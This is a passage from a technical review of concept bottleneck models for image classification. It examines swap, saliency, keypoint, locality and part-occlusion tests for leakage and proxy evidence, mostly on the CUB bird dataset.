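The architecture of an ordinary CBM gives the concept scores a common source of variation. Each raw score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The feature vector is the same for every concept, so a photograph with a longer one gets more extreme scores for all of them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.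 They conclude that the lengths carried information about the species. However, fixing the lengths also confines every raw score to between −1 and 1, which may have made the label predictor harder to train, so the drop in species accuracy probably overstates how much information the lengths carried.

### Swapping parts between models

If two models both predict "black wings" and mean the same thing by it, their parts should be interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this idea into a test. They train several CBMs separately and connect the concept predictor of model b to the label predictor of model a. The swap drop is

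Δ(b→a) = accuracy of model a − accuracy of a's label predictor with b's concept scores,

and the retention is the second accuracy divided by the first.

Suppose model a gives crows a "black wings" score of 0.8 and ravens 0.9, while model b gives crows 0.9 and ravens 0.8. Each model labels every bird correctly with its own parts. After the swap, a's label predictor receives b's scores and labels crows as ravens and ravens as crows, so accuracy falls to 50%. If b had used the same values as a, the swap drop would be zero, although both models would have the same surplus information as before.

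Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint CBMs on CUB. They also trained models on simple synthetic images in which a coloured shape determines one of five classes, and varied the weight λ of the concept loss.

| Jointly trained CBMs | Original parts | Swapped parts | Concept accuracy | Label predictor with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, λ = 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% | 99.5% |
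| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

On the synthetic images, weak concept training left label accuracy almost perfect but made parts from different models incompatible. Results varied widely between pairs of models because each model had learned its own code, and a few of the codes matched by chance.

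However, a developer would notice these cases without swapping anything, because a concept accuracy of 52% or 57% is close to guessing for a yes-or-no concept. The difficult cases are models like those of Parisini and colleagues, which had 100% concept accuracy but still depended heavily on the decimals. The experiments with low λ do not show whether a swap would expose such a model.

On CUB, the average swap drop was 0.49 points. Individual swaps varied by several points, mainly because one of the five concept predictors was weaker than the others and lowered accuracy with every label predictor. Changing only the label predictor lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

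They also looked for photographs on which the five concept predictors disagreed. For one groove-billed ani, a black bird, all five predicted black plumage with high confidence, but their scores for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model labelled the bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Such disagreement identifies unreliable scores, but agreement does not show that a score is reliable, because all five predictors could have learned the same shortcut.

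### Models that hide information in the same way

A 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt the reassuring result on CUB. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research discussion site, describes jointly trained CBMs with 109 bird concepts and image-level labels. These models clearly leaked information, identifying about 70% of the birds, compared with about 40% for sequentially trained models. When true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the joint models fell to about 15%, while the sequential models reached about 30%.

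The post's author expected each model to encode the extra information in its own way. He or she planned to remove it by training pairs of models with their "wires crossed", so that each label predictor would receive scores from either concept predictor. This training barely affected accuracy, and each label predictor had already worked well with the other model's scores beforehand. The two models had learned the same concepts and encoded the extra information in similar ways.

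Both models started from the same image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Unlike these, two models trained from scratch did not share a code. They were also much less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also started all their models from the same pretrained network, Inception-v3, which the post uses too. Their small swap drop on CUB could therefore mean that the models leak little, or that they leak in the same way. Shared pretraining does not always make models leak in the same way, since their synthetic models had the same starting point and still became incompatible at low λ. A large swap drop between models with similar settings is therefore good evidence that the label predictors depend on something other than the concepts, but we can infer little about leakage from a small drop.

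Another result in the post helps explain how hidden information can survive a swap. The label predictor of a sequentially trained model did better with scores from joint models than with the scores it was trained on, even though it had never had a chance to learn a private code from those models. The joint concept predictors must have changed the conditions under which they marked a concept as present, in ways that helped a label predictor that uses the concepts in their ordinary sense.

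In the raven example from the first section, "large size" counts in favour of raven. A joint model that recognises a raven from its bill can raise the "large size" score even if the photograph does not show how big the bird is. Any label predictor that associates large size with ravens will then be more likely to predict raven, so swapping label predictors cannot expose the problem. With class-level labels, the raised score also counts as correct.

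This suggests a variation on the test in which a gain in accuracy is a possible sign of leakage. A researcher would feed a joint model's scores to a sequential model's label predictor and check whether it is more accurate than with the sequential model's own scores. A gain could also mean that the joint model predicts the concepts better, so the two models would need similar concept accuracy. Swapping parts between models with different architectures or pretraining would make the standard swap test harder and more informative than using five runs from one starting point.

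Training settings also affect the result of a swap. The post reports that label predictors were less accurate on scores from models trained with a different weight on the concept loss, and that accuracy fell further as the difference between the weights grew. A swap between models with different weights can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy even if neither model leaks more than usual.

Although the codes are similar, a small classifier could tell with 82% to 98% accuracy which of two models had produced a set of concept scores. The author sees this as encouraging, because it suggests that hiding information leaves a noticeable trace. But the classifier did equally well on pairs of models with the same settings, so it may have picked up accidental differences between training runs.

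### Rare concepts

The author also guessed that the extra information would go into low-entropy concepts, which otherwise carry little information. A concept present in half of the photographs has an entropy of 1 bit, while one present in 2% has only 0.14 bits. To test the guess, the author measured how much each concept's scores in the joint models differed from those in a sequential model. The differences tended to be larger for low-entropy concepts, and this tendency was stronger when the concept loss had more weight. The correlation between entropy and the size of the difference was always negative, but its strength varied a good deal between models.

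The measurement supports the guess but doesn't prove it, because it shows which scores changed most, not how much species information each one gained. If the guess is right, rare concepts deserve particular attention in a leakage test. A label predictor can treat scores of 0.01 and 0.03 differently, although a user would read both as "absent". LEAK may be well suited to finding such leakage, since the true value of a rare concept often correlates only weakly with the label, which would place the concept early in the ranking.

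### Routes that each test can detect

None of these tests records which part of a photograph a concept score depends on. They can detect proxy evidence only if it makes the scores more informative than the true concepts, or if two models use different proxies.

| Test | Bypass | Surplus information | Proxy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass gap | Yes, if the gap is well above that of an ordinary CBM | No | No |
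| Encoding gap | No | Only what rounding removes | No |
| Embedding gap | Yes, but it also counts information that the model does not use | No | No |
| LEAK | No | Yes, if a linear classifier can use it and the true concepts do not already determine the label | Only if it adds information about the label |
| Oracle impurity score | Only if applied to the vectors, and only for information about other concepts | Only information about other concepts | Only if it changes how well a score predicts other concepts |
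| Swap test | Only if the hidden vectors are swapped too, and the models encode them differently | Only if the models encode it differently | Only if the models use different proxies and their scores differ as a result |

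## Locality, and tests of where a concept score looks

Researchers can find out where a "black wings" score comes from without hiding any part of the bird. They can locate the evidence in the image, or compare scores across images that differ only in ways that should not affect the score.

### Local regions and grounding

Raman and colleagues define the local region of a concept in an image as a minimal set of input features that fully determines the concept's value. In a photograph, the local region of "black wings" is the set of pixels that show the wings, or enough of them to tell the colour. A model respects locality if each concept score depends only on that concept's local region. Two images with the same pixels in that region must then get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. If a concept describes the whole image, its local region is the whole image, so every model respects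 locality for that concept.

Grounding is different from locality. A score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. A "black wings" score that depends only on wing pixels respects locality, but it is not grounded if it responds to the wing's outline and not its colour.

Taken literally, the definition of a local region can include the wrong part of an object when concepts are strongly correlated. If the birds with black wings in a dataset are exactly those with a heavy black bill, a few bill pixels also determine the value of "black wings", so the bill would count as a local region for that concept. Raman and colleagues evidently mean the part that the concept describes, because they write that features outside the region have no effect on whether the concept is present.

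Saralajew and colleagues use "locality" in a weaker sense, for models that compute each concept score from one small patch of the image, wherever that patch lies. A score can be local in this sense and still come from the wrong part of the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives the example of a model that computes a throat-colour score from a patch of wing, which works as long as that patch predicts the colour of the throat.

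### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a neutral image to the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the network's last feature map, a coarse grid with a list of features in each cell. It weights the features by their effect on the score and stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

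The wing and leg maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* did not match those parts. Wrong predictions cannot explain the mismatch, because the maps came from training photographs on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, one model's maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head looked alike. Someone who saw only the breast map might conclude that the model had used the right evidence, although the bill map highlighted the same pixels.

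Saliency maps are weak evidence for several reasons. They estimate influence, and different methods can give different maps for the same score. Grad-CAM also assumes that each cell of the last feature map describes the part of the photograph at the same position. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that this need not hold in deep networks. A cell in a deep layer can draw on most of the image, so a map may highlight the wing when the information came from the head. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that a map describes one image and one model, so a few striking examples do not show how common a fault is.

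### Scoring the peak of a map

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) use the pointing game in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* to measure the fraction of samples in which the highest point of a concept's map falls inside a mask that outlines the concept.

Heidemann and colleagues tried the pointing game on computer-generated scenes in which two shapes, a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), usually appeared together, with a correlation of 0.89. A separate test on uncorrelated scenes showed that the model had not learned to recognise the icosphere properly. The pointing game revealed this problem, but accuracy on ordinary test images, which had the same correlation as the training images, did not. They still advise combining the pointing game with other tests because it has the same weaknesses as the saliency maps it relies on.

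They had no concept masks for CUB, so they used a test that needs neither maps nor masks. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on photographs where both concepts are present or both absent with accuracy on photographs where only one is present. A model that uses one concept as a proxy for the other should do worse on the second group. On CUB, accuracy was lower on that group for strongly correlated pairs. The drawback is that photographs with only one of the two concepts are rarest for the most strongly correlated pairs, where a proxy is most likely.

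Huang and colleagues built a benchmark from CUB's part annotations instead. They crop each photograph to the bird, find the peak of the concept's map and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. The concept trustworthiness score is

S = average over concepts of (photographs with the part inside the box / photographs that contain the concept).

A hit means the part's keypoint lies within 45 pixels of the peak both horizontally and vertically. The table shows the range of scores over five convolutional networks and three vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The post-hoc CBM adds concepts to an already trained network.

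| Model | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

If the images measured 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, the box would cover 16% of the image. A point chosen at random would then score about as well as an ordinary CBM built on a transformer. Hard CBMs did little better than ordinary ones, which makes sense because rounding a concept score does not change which part of the image it came from.

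The last row is not fully comparable with the others. Huang and colleagues made the maps for the first four models with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, but their own model produces its maps itself. They also trained it with a penalty that pulls together the map centres of concepts about the same part. Some of its advantage may therefore come from how they obtained the maps. The transformers' low scores could also partly mean that Grad-CAM++ works poorly on them.

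Species accuracy barely reflects these differences, since every model in the table identified between 76.9% and 83.7% of the birds. Ramachandram observed the same within a single design. His model has a separate slot for each of 12 body parts, and a concept about the throat can read only from the throat slot. Without further guidance, the slots spread out over the bird but did not settle on the parts they were named after, and pointing accuracy was near chance. Training the slots on keypoints from well under 1% of the photographs raised pointing accuracy to roughly three quarters of the level reached with all the keypoints. Species accuracy stayed within a percentage point of a fully supervised model's throughout. However, the slots read features from a vision transformer, which mixes information from across the image, so a slot centred on the throat may still contain information from elsewhere.

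### The keypoint test on patch-based models

Saralajew and colleagues avoided saliency maps by testing the restricted model from their audit. It uses BagNet-33, a network in which each feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for the concept and uses the highest similarity as the concept score. Only the patch with the highest similarity determines the score, so its location is known exactly. The restriction lowers species accuracy, and the test does not work on ordinary CBMs and CEMs because their features cover too much of the image.

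The researchers counted a peak as correct if the centre of the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part's keypoint in a 224-by-224-pixel image. They included a concept only if it was present in the photograph, the crowdworker was at least fairly sure of it, the model predicted it and the keypoint was visible. This left about 68,000 image–concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on image-level labels. Neither model was trained on keypoints.

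| Part that the concept describes | Correct peaks, class-level labels | Correct peaks, image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All parts | 42% | 48% |

A model that relied on the head for every concept would also score well on head concepts, so the 80% for those concepts is not clear evidence of success. The low figures for the other parts suggest that the class-level model often does rely on the head for unrelated concepts. The photographs of the winning patches also suggest this, since the strongest examples for concepts unrelated to the head include many head patches.

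A stricter test supports this reading. It takes pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checks whether each concept's peak is closer to its own part than to the other. A model that always used the head would usually be right about the throat and wrong about the belly, and so score about 50%. The class-level model scored 51.9% and the image-level model 56.9%, so even the better one barely distinguishes such parts.

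The test's rule about visible keypoints also excludes photographs in which the part is hidden, where a proxy would be easiest to recognise. If the model predicts "black wings" when the wing is hidden, its evidence must lie elsewhere.

### Why the head stands in for other parts

With class-level labels, a model can predict every concept by recognising the species, and Saralajew and colleagues point out that a bird's head is highly distinctive of its species. During training, the model learns to favour whichever patch best predicts the label. For a species labelled "black tail", a head patch still predicts the label when the tail is out of view and a tail patch fails.

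Image-level labels weaken this incentive because two photographs of the same species can have different labels for the tail, and the head cannot explain the difference. The ratio of correct peaks on head concepts to those on body concepts fell from 4.4 to 1.3. This fits a warning in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that, without tests on data with image-level concepts, people may wrongly assume that CBMs cannot use meaningful features. But the change barely affected tails and legs. The audit suggests that they are too small and too close to the edge of the bird for a coarse grid of patches.

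Raman and colleagues show mathematically how little a model may need to see of a part. Suppose that a model knows s other concepts perfectly. Each of them has, with a probability of at least β, a value that reveals the unknown concept with an error rate of at most α. The model goes through these clues in turn, uses the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. Its error rate is then at most

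α + (1 − β)ˢ,

where the second term is the probability that no clue applies. With five clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5 (invented figures), the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The model could be right about the tail 92% of the time without using a single tail pixel. The proof treats the clues as independent of one another, which the features of a bird are not, so the formula illustrates the problem better than it predicts error rates on CUB.

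### Changing everything outside the region

Instead of locating the evidence, one can alter the rest of the image and see whether the score changes. Raman and colleagues call their strictest version of this test "locality leakage". For an image x and k concepts it is

(1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where the maximum is over all images x′ that are identical to x inside the local region of concept j. A value of 0 means that nothing outside the region can affect the scores, and 1 means that outside changes can move every score across its whole range. To search for the worst case, the researchers repeatedly adjust the outside pixels in the direction that changes the score most.

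This quantity measures how sensitive a score is to irrelevant pixels, whether or not those pixels contain information about the label. It therefore does not measure leakage, despite its name.

The main experiment used images with one, two, four or eight positions, each showing a triangle or a square. The concepts were the shapes at each position. The shapes were independent, so there were no shortcuts to learn. All the models, which had three to seven layers, reached perfect concept and label accuracy. Yet their locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every setting and above 0.9 for every seven-layer model. Depth seemed to be responsible, because seven-layer models still reached 1.0 when the researchers held the number of parameters or the size of the receptive field constant. In fully connected networks, however, extra layers did not consistently raise the score.

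Changes to training did not eliminate locality leakage. Models trained for 30 or more epochs had perfect accuracy and a locality leakage of at least 0.9, and stopping earlier lowered accuracy. Training on adversarially altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Leakage was 0.72 for a CEM and 0.64 for a probabilistic CBM, compared with 1.00 for a seven-layer CBM.

Two further results distinguish locality leakage from information leakage. The oracle impurity score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth, although locality leakage varied widely. Adding a direct connection from the image to the label, which Havasi and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for leakage in concept scores, left locality leakage near 1 in the five- and seven-layer models.

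A high value does not mean that a model relies on outside pixels in ordinary images, because the search can produce images that would never occur in practice. Raman and colleagues added a penalty on large changes and still found slightly altered images that gave values near 1. This shows that the models are fragile, but not that they normally use the wrong shape. Blacking out unrelated shapes moved the scores of the seven-layer CBM by only 0.05 on average.

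### Comparing images with the same concept value

Raman and colleagues also define "locality intervention", which uses only realistic images. The formula is the same, except that x′ must be another image from the dataset with the same true value for concept j. The maximum is the largest difference in score between x and any dataset image that should get the same answer.

This version no longer keeps the local region fixed. Two photographs of black wings can differ in lighting or pose, and a score may change for that reason alone. Because the formula takes the maximum, a single badly scored photograph can also determine the result. The two measures can disagree completely, as three versions of the four-species model show:

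| How the model scores "black wings" | Locality leakage | Locality intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores read from the wings | 0 | 0 |
| Exact scores read from the bill | 1 | 0 |
| Graded scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) read from the wings | 0 | 0.1 |

Altering the bill can switch the second model's score from 1 to 0, so the adversarial search detects its use of proxy evidence. Locality intervention, the in-distribution measure, does not detect this because every crow and raven in the dataset has the same kind of bill. It does detect the surplus information in the third model, which uses the right part of the image but gives crows and ravens different scores.

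Raman and colleagues used locality intervention to study the effect of training data. They kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in a dataset and found that scores became more consistent as the variety increased. With half of the combinations, the locality intervention value was 0.06 on the images with eight shapes, and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They recommend large datasets with diverse combinations, so that a model can learn to tell concepts apart. But removing combinations also removes the images that contain them, so part of the improvement may come from having more training data. CUB also has little variety when labels are class-level, because its 200 species give at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts.

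## Hiding an annotated part: procedure and results

The tests in the previous section check whether a concept score stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Part occlusion checks whether the score changes when a researcher hides the relevant part, such as whether the "black wings" score falls when the wings are hidden. It can be used on any image model, including the ordinary CBMs and CEMs on which the keypoint test does not work. In most models tested this way, hiding a part changed its concept score only slightly, or about as much as hiding a different part did.

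### The five steps

The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign each concept to the part of the object that shows it.
2. Find that part in the image.
3. Hide it and run the model on the altered image.
4. Record the change in the concept score, and whether the label changes.
5. Repeat with control masks, which hide a random area or an unrelated part.

Each step involves choices that can affect the result. To assign concepts to parts, Saralajew and colleagues map the CUB concepts to 17 groups of keypoints. Bill concepts go with the beak, for example, and "underparts" concepts with the belly and breast. The mapping leaves out size, shape and primary colour, which describe the whole bird. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) excludes the same three properties, which account for 34 of CUB's 312 attributes, and assigns the other 278 to regions. Ramachandram keeps size and shape but has the model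 score them from the whole bird.

Concepts that span several parts are harder to place. Saralajew and colleagues assign "upperparts" concepts to the back and the crown. The crown is on the head, so if a mask covers both the back and the crown, a model that relies on the head for every concept will seem to respond correctly.

On CUB, researchers choose the size of the patch around a keypoint. Other datasets have a box around each object, and the box also covers some background. Some parts come in pairs, so a patch over one wing may leave the other in view.

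Researchers have filled the hidden area with black, with the average colour of the training images, or with a blurred copy of itself. None of these fills is neutral. Black pixels over a raven's wing still look like a black wing, so the score might not fall even if the model uses the wings. Blurring removes outlines and patterns, but a gentle blur leaves most of the colour, and many CUB concepts are colours. Computer-generated scenes can be rendered again without the object, which is cleaner than filling the area.

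Control masks are necessary because any mask makes a photograph look unusual, and that alone can lower a score. If hiding the wings lowers the "black wings" score by 0.3, but hiding a random patch of the same size lowers it just as much, the model may not be using the wings. A random patch can miss the bird, so it mainly measures the effect of a hole in the picture. Hiding an unrelated part, such as the legs, also measures the effect of seeing less of the bird.

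### Relevant and irrelevant masking

Raman and colleagues express the test in two formulas, which form their third measure of locality. For an image x and k concepts, relevant masking is

(1/k) Σⱼ |g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where M(x, j) is the image with the local region of concept j masked. Irrelevant masking is

(1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σᵢ |g(M(x, i))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where i runs over Sⱼ, the set of concepts whose local regions do not overlap with that of concept j. A model that respects locality should have a high value for relevant masking and a low one for irrelevant masking.

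The table uses invented figures to compare two models on a photograph of a raven. Both models score the concepts "black wings" and "heavy bill" at 0.9, but one uses the correct part for each concept and the other uses the bill for both.

| | Right part for each concept | Bill for both concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "black wings" with the wings hidden | 0.8 | 0 |
| Change in "heavy bill" with the bill hidden | 0.8 | 0.8 |
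| Relevant masking | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Change in "black wings" with the bill hidden | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change in "heavy bill" with the wings hidden | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant masking | 0 | 0.4 |

The second model has a relevant masking of 0.4, which looks respectable until one sees that its irrelevant masking is the same.

Because the formulas use absolute values, a rise in the score counts as much as a fall. They also include concepts that the image does not show. If a bird has no red on its wings, the "red wing" score is already close to 0, and hiding the wing should leave it there. This limits how high relevant masking can go. Suppose that a model scores a concept perfectly, that the concept is present in a fraction p of the images, and that the score becomes a whenever the part is hidden. The average change is then

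p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a.

If a concept is present in a tenth of the images and its score drops to 0 when the part is hidden, the result is 0.1, even though the model relies completely on the part. If the concept is present in half of the images, the result is 0.5 whatever the value of a. A low result for relevant masking is therefore not a fault in itself and has to be compared with the result for irrelevant masking.

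### Missing bills and missing digits

Heidemann and colleagues removed first the bill and then the whole head from a CUB photograph. They tested five concept predictors that differed only in their random starting points. Three concepts described the bill as black, shorter than the head, and "all-purpose" in shape. The predictors still gave high scores to all three with the bill removed, and to two of them with the whole head removed.

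This result comes from a single photograph, but it doesn't depend on a control mask. Control masks show how much of a fall in the score any damage to the image would have caused. Here the scores stayed high, so the predictors must have used other evidence for the bill, perhaps from the rest of the bird.

The same team also removed digits from German traffic signs. The dataset has about 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, for which they defined 43 concepts covering colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. They chose the concepts "number 1" and "number 2", whose correlation is 0.64. Removing the 1 from a sign barely changed the score for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both. On average, the predictors therefore seemed to use the 2 as evidence for the 1.

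The accuracy comparison that Heidemann and colleagues also used on CUB gave a different impression. On signs with only one of the two digits, accuracy was lower for "number 2" but about the same for "number 1", which would suggest that the models had learned the 1 properly and the 2 badly. The researchers think both concepts may depend on further features that comparing two concepts cannot capture. The five predictors also varied widely on the sign without the 2, and for some, neither digit seemed to matter.

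Editing photographs by hand is too slow for a whole dataset, so Heidemann and colleagues measured the effect systematically only on computer-generated scenes. Each scene has two to four objects, drawn from six shapes. For a given shape, they render every test scene again without it and calculate

concept removal accuracy = true positives that change from "present" to "absent" / all true positives,

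where a true positive is a scene in which the model correctly detects the shape.

They applied this to the torus and icosphere model described earlier. Like the pointing game, concept removal accuracy indicated that the model had not learned the icosphere properly. If a model uses the torus to predict "icosphere", nearly all its true positives for the icosphere are scenes that contain both objects. Removing the icosphere leaves the torus in place, so the model still predicts "icosphere" and removal accuracy for that concept is close to 0.

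The measure counts only changes that cross the threshold between "absent" and "present". With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no response, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full response.

### Masks on birds and everyday objects

Raman and colleagues applied their two formulas to several thousand real photographs as well as to their images of triangles and squares. On CUB, they blacked out the pixels that were within 30% of the image width from a part's centre and closer to that part than to any other. On COCO, where each concept was the presence of one of ten kinds of object, they blacked out the objects' bounding boxes. The table gives averages over three training runs.

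| Dataset | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

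The CBM's 0.500 on the artificial images is what the formula above gives for a perfect model if each concept is true half the time. Hiding the wrong shape changed the CBM's scores only about a tenth as much as hiding the right one. In the CEM, the two had almost the same effect. Raman and colleagues chose the shapes independently, so this cannot be because one shape is a clue to another. The CEM's concept scores react to changes anywhere in the picture.

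On CUB, none of the four models distinguished clearly between a concept's own part and an unrelated one. The CBM came closest, with a difference of 0.006, about 5% of the total change. For the other three, the difference was 0.001, no larger than the variation between training runs.

The results on COCO were better. Hiding an object changed the CBM's score for it by about one and a half times as much as hiding a different object did. For the probabilistic CBM the ratio was three, although hiding a different object changed its score very little. The CEM's difference of 0.004 was smaller than its variation between runs. Objects in a scene occur in more varied combinations than the parts of a bird, which may be why the models learned to tell them apart. The boxes also hide an entire object, while the CUB masks may hide only a piece of the head, because CUB has separate keypoints for the beak,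 crown, forehead, eyes, nape and throat, and each mask stops halfway to the next keypoint. Hiding any one of these parts could therefore leave most of the head visible to a model that uses it to recognise the species.

The formulas measure changes in the score, but Raman and colleagues interpret the COCO and CUB values as a loss of at most 15% in accuracy, and Saralajew and colleagues also describe some of them as changes in concept accuracy. A score can fall by 0.15, from 0.95 to 0.80, without making the prediction wrong, so the loss in accuracy could be much smaller.

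In the first of two further experiments on the choice of mask, Raman and colleagues filled the mask with each pixel's average value over the training images instead of black, and compared every pairing of a hidden part with a part that the concepts describe. With either fill, hiding the belly affected belly concepts no more than concepts about the back or the forehead. The change for back concepts was 0.10. The mask's colour is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

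The second experiment varied the radius of the mask over the tail from 1% to 30% of the image width, and this time the mask covered neighbouring parts too. The largest mask covers 28% of a square image when it lies entirely within it. The researchers looked only at tail colours and shapes that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. They expected this confidence to fall towards 50%, since the tail was hidden. Larger masks changed the predictions more, but even the largest did not change them much. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from the chest, and that it may have learned to do this from training photographs in which the tail is out of view.

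### Deleting parts in label-free models

Label-free CBMs, which learn without human concept labels, also often predict a concept from evidence outside the part it describes. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, two designs from the earlier comparison of LEAK values, and their own model, which they train to use the part of the image that matches each concept.

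The concepts combined a description with a part, such as "striped blue wing". The language model GPT-4o proposed them and judged which ones each image showed. The researchers drew boxes around the parts in 300 images from each of three datasets (CUB, animals from ImageNet, and cars) and around lesions in 100 images of skin disease. For every concept that was present, they set the pixels in its box to black and compared the scores before and after.

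| Model | Score kept on CUB | Drop on CUB | Drop on animals | Drop on cars | Drop on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 87.2% | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.164 |
| VLG-CBM | 90.4% | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.104 |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 79.3% | 0.177 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.273 |

The two existing models kept 87% and 90% of their CUB scores when the relevant part was hidden. VLG-CBM kept nearly 99% of its score on the animals. An object detector supplies VLG-CBM's concept labels, but the model's concept predictor can still use the whole image.

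Jeon and colleagues' own model had the largest drop on every dataset, but even that drop was modest. A drop of 0.177, or about 21%, implies that the score fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68 when the part was deleted. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would on average still predict that the missing part's concept was present.

This experiment had no control masks, so some of each drop may come from having a black rectangle anywhere in the picture. Results from Raman and colleagues suggest that this effect can be large. In their label-free CBM, hiding the right part of a bird changed the score by 0.053, and hiding a wrong part changed it by 0.052. If the same held here, almost none of the 0.110 drop for LF-CBM would be specific to the hidden part.

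Jeon and colleagues' model may likewise show larger drops because it uses the right part more, or only because black rectangles disturb it more. On CUB, its saliency maps covered the annotated part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% for LF-CBM and 54% for VLG-CBM, which supports the first explanation. However, the model's training directly adjusts a quantity much like these maps, so repeating the deletion test with control masks would give better evidence.

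### Blurred parts in the 2026 audit

Saralajew and colleagues compared a CEM with their restricted local-patch model, both trained on class-level labels. For each concept that was present, they blurred its part and recorded the drop in the score. As controls, they repeated this with a random mask and with a mask on an unrelated part. They averaged the results over the groups of parts.

They report the drop for a concept's own part and two contrasts, which are the differences between that drop and the drops under the control masks. Subtracting a contrast from the first drop therefore gives the drop under the control mask:

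| | Local-patch model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Drop with the concept's own part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Contrast with a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Drop with a random mask | 0.437 − 0.355 = 0.082 | 0.034 − 0.017 = 0.017 |
| Contrast with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Drop with an unrelated part blurred | 0.437 − 0.153 = 0.284 | 0.034 − 0.003 = 0.031 |
| Pairs in which the predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |
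| Image–concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |

In the CEM, a random mask had half the effect of a mask on the part a concept describes, and a mask on an unrelated part had about 90% of the effect, so the concept scores hardly depended on which part of the bird was missing. The predicted species changed in about a fifth of the pairs, and a user would then see a new species next to an almost unchanged score for the hidden part.

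The audit does not report how often the predicted species changed under the control masks. Blurring any part of a bird could make a model switch between two similar species, so it is unclear how many of the CEM's changes depended on which part was blurred.

The 29.1% for the local-patch model is even harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues describe it as a change in the model's own class prediction, but they never trained this model's label predictor, and elsewhere in the paper they obtain its species labels from a separate probe. If the figure comes from the untrained predictor, it is weak evidence of how the concepts affect the label.

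Blurring the right part lowered the local-patch model's concept scores more than five times as much as a random mask did. Blurring an unrelated part of the bird caused a drop of 0.284, about two thirds of the drop for the right part and much more than the drop for a random mask. The model seems to use the right evidence, but at least some of the other parts must also have mattered to the score.

### How an average over parts can hide a failure

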